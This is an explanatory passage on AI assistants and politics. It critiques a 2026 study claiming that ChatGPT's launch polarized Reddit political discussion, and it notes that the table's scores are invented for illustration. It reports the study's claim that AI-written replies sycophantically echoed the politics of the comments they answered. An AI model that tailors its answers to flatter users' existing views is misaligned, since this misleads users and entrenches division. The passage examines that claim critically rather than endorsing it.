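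Guidance from the Trump administration pushes partly in the other direction. It encourages companies to make their models neutral by default but allows slanted answers when users ask for them. Hall argues that companies should offer a menu of labelled viewpoints instead of quietly guessing what each user wants. A user could then consult an opposing viewpoint without changing assistants, and would know which way it leaned.

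### Political discussion after ChatGPT's launch

A single assistant could also divide people by reinforcing what each of them already thought. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for signs of this in Reddit's largest political forum after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments and scored each by whether its phrases were more typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. "Gun violence" counts as liberal, for example, and "illegal immigrants" as conservative. They then compared the change from autumn to winter in 2022–23 with the change a year earlier.

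Compared with the earlier year, liberals' comments became 0.003 points more liberal on a scale from −1 to 1, and conservatives' became more conservative by the same amount. Most comments score so close to zero that even this shift would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments also became slightly less hostile. Wang and colleagues attribute the polarization to sycophancy, because replies that looked AI-written moved towards the politics of whatever they answered, which reinforced views when people replied to their own side.

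The study's method of classifying people could produce the same polarization by itself. Each person was labelled liberal or conservative based on her comments between June and 1 December 2021, which includes the autumn of the comparison year. Someone who happened to write about gun violence that autumn would be labelled liberal, then return to her usual topics in the winter. The following year's comments were not used for labelling, so they would not show this shift. These invented scores describe a person whose politics never change.

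| Year | Autumn | Winter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | −0.003 (used to label her) | 0 | +0.003 |
| 2022–23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the first year's change from the second's gives −0.003, which looks like a move to the left after ChatGPT's launch. For someone labelled conservative by chance, the same subtraction gives an apparent move to the right. The error would be largest for people who comment rarely, since their label depends on only a few comments. Wang and colleagues did find much more polarization among less active users than among more active ones; among liberals, it was about four times as much. They interpret this as a sign of AI use, because the less active users' writing also came to look more like a chatbot's.

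Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with false launch dates, earlier than the real one, and found no polarization. That is some evidence that the original result wasn't due to a general trend or the midterm elections. But changing the date also changes how the comparison overlaps with the labelling period, so these checks don't rule out the labelling problem. They also can't rule out the effects of later events, such as the fight over the House speakership in January 2023.

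The labelling problem doesn't affect the fall in hostility, because nobody was labelled by how hostile they were. Hostility fell most clearly among the most active users, whose writing showed little sign of AI use, and it also fell in comments that looked human. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-written comments improved the tone of the whole forum. But autumn 2022 had a midterm campaign, unlike autumn 2021, so people may instead have calmed down once the voting was over.

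The evidence for sycophancy depends on identifying which comments had AI help, and the detector was poor at this. It gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being written by a human, although three of the four periods in the study came before ChatGPT existed. The measure of politics is also crude. It counts phrases without distinguishing support from opposition, so a long reply that repeats a post's terms to argue against them can look like agreement.
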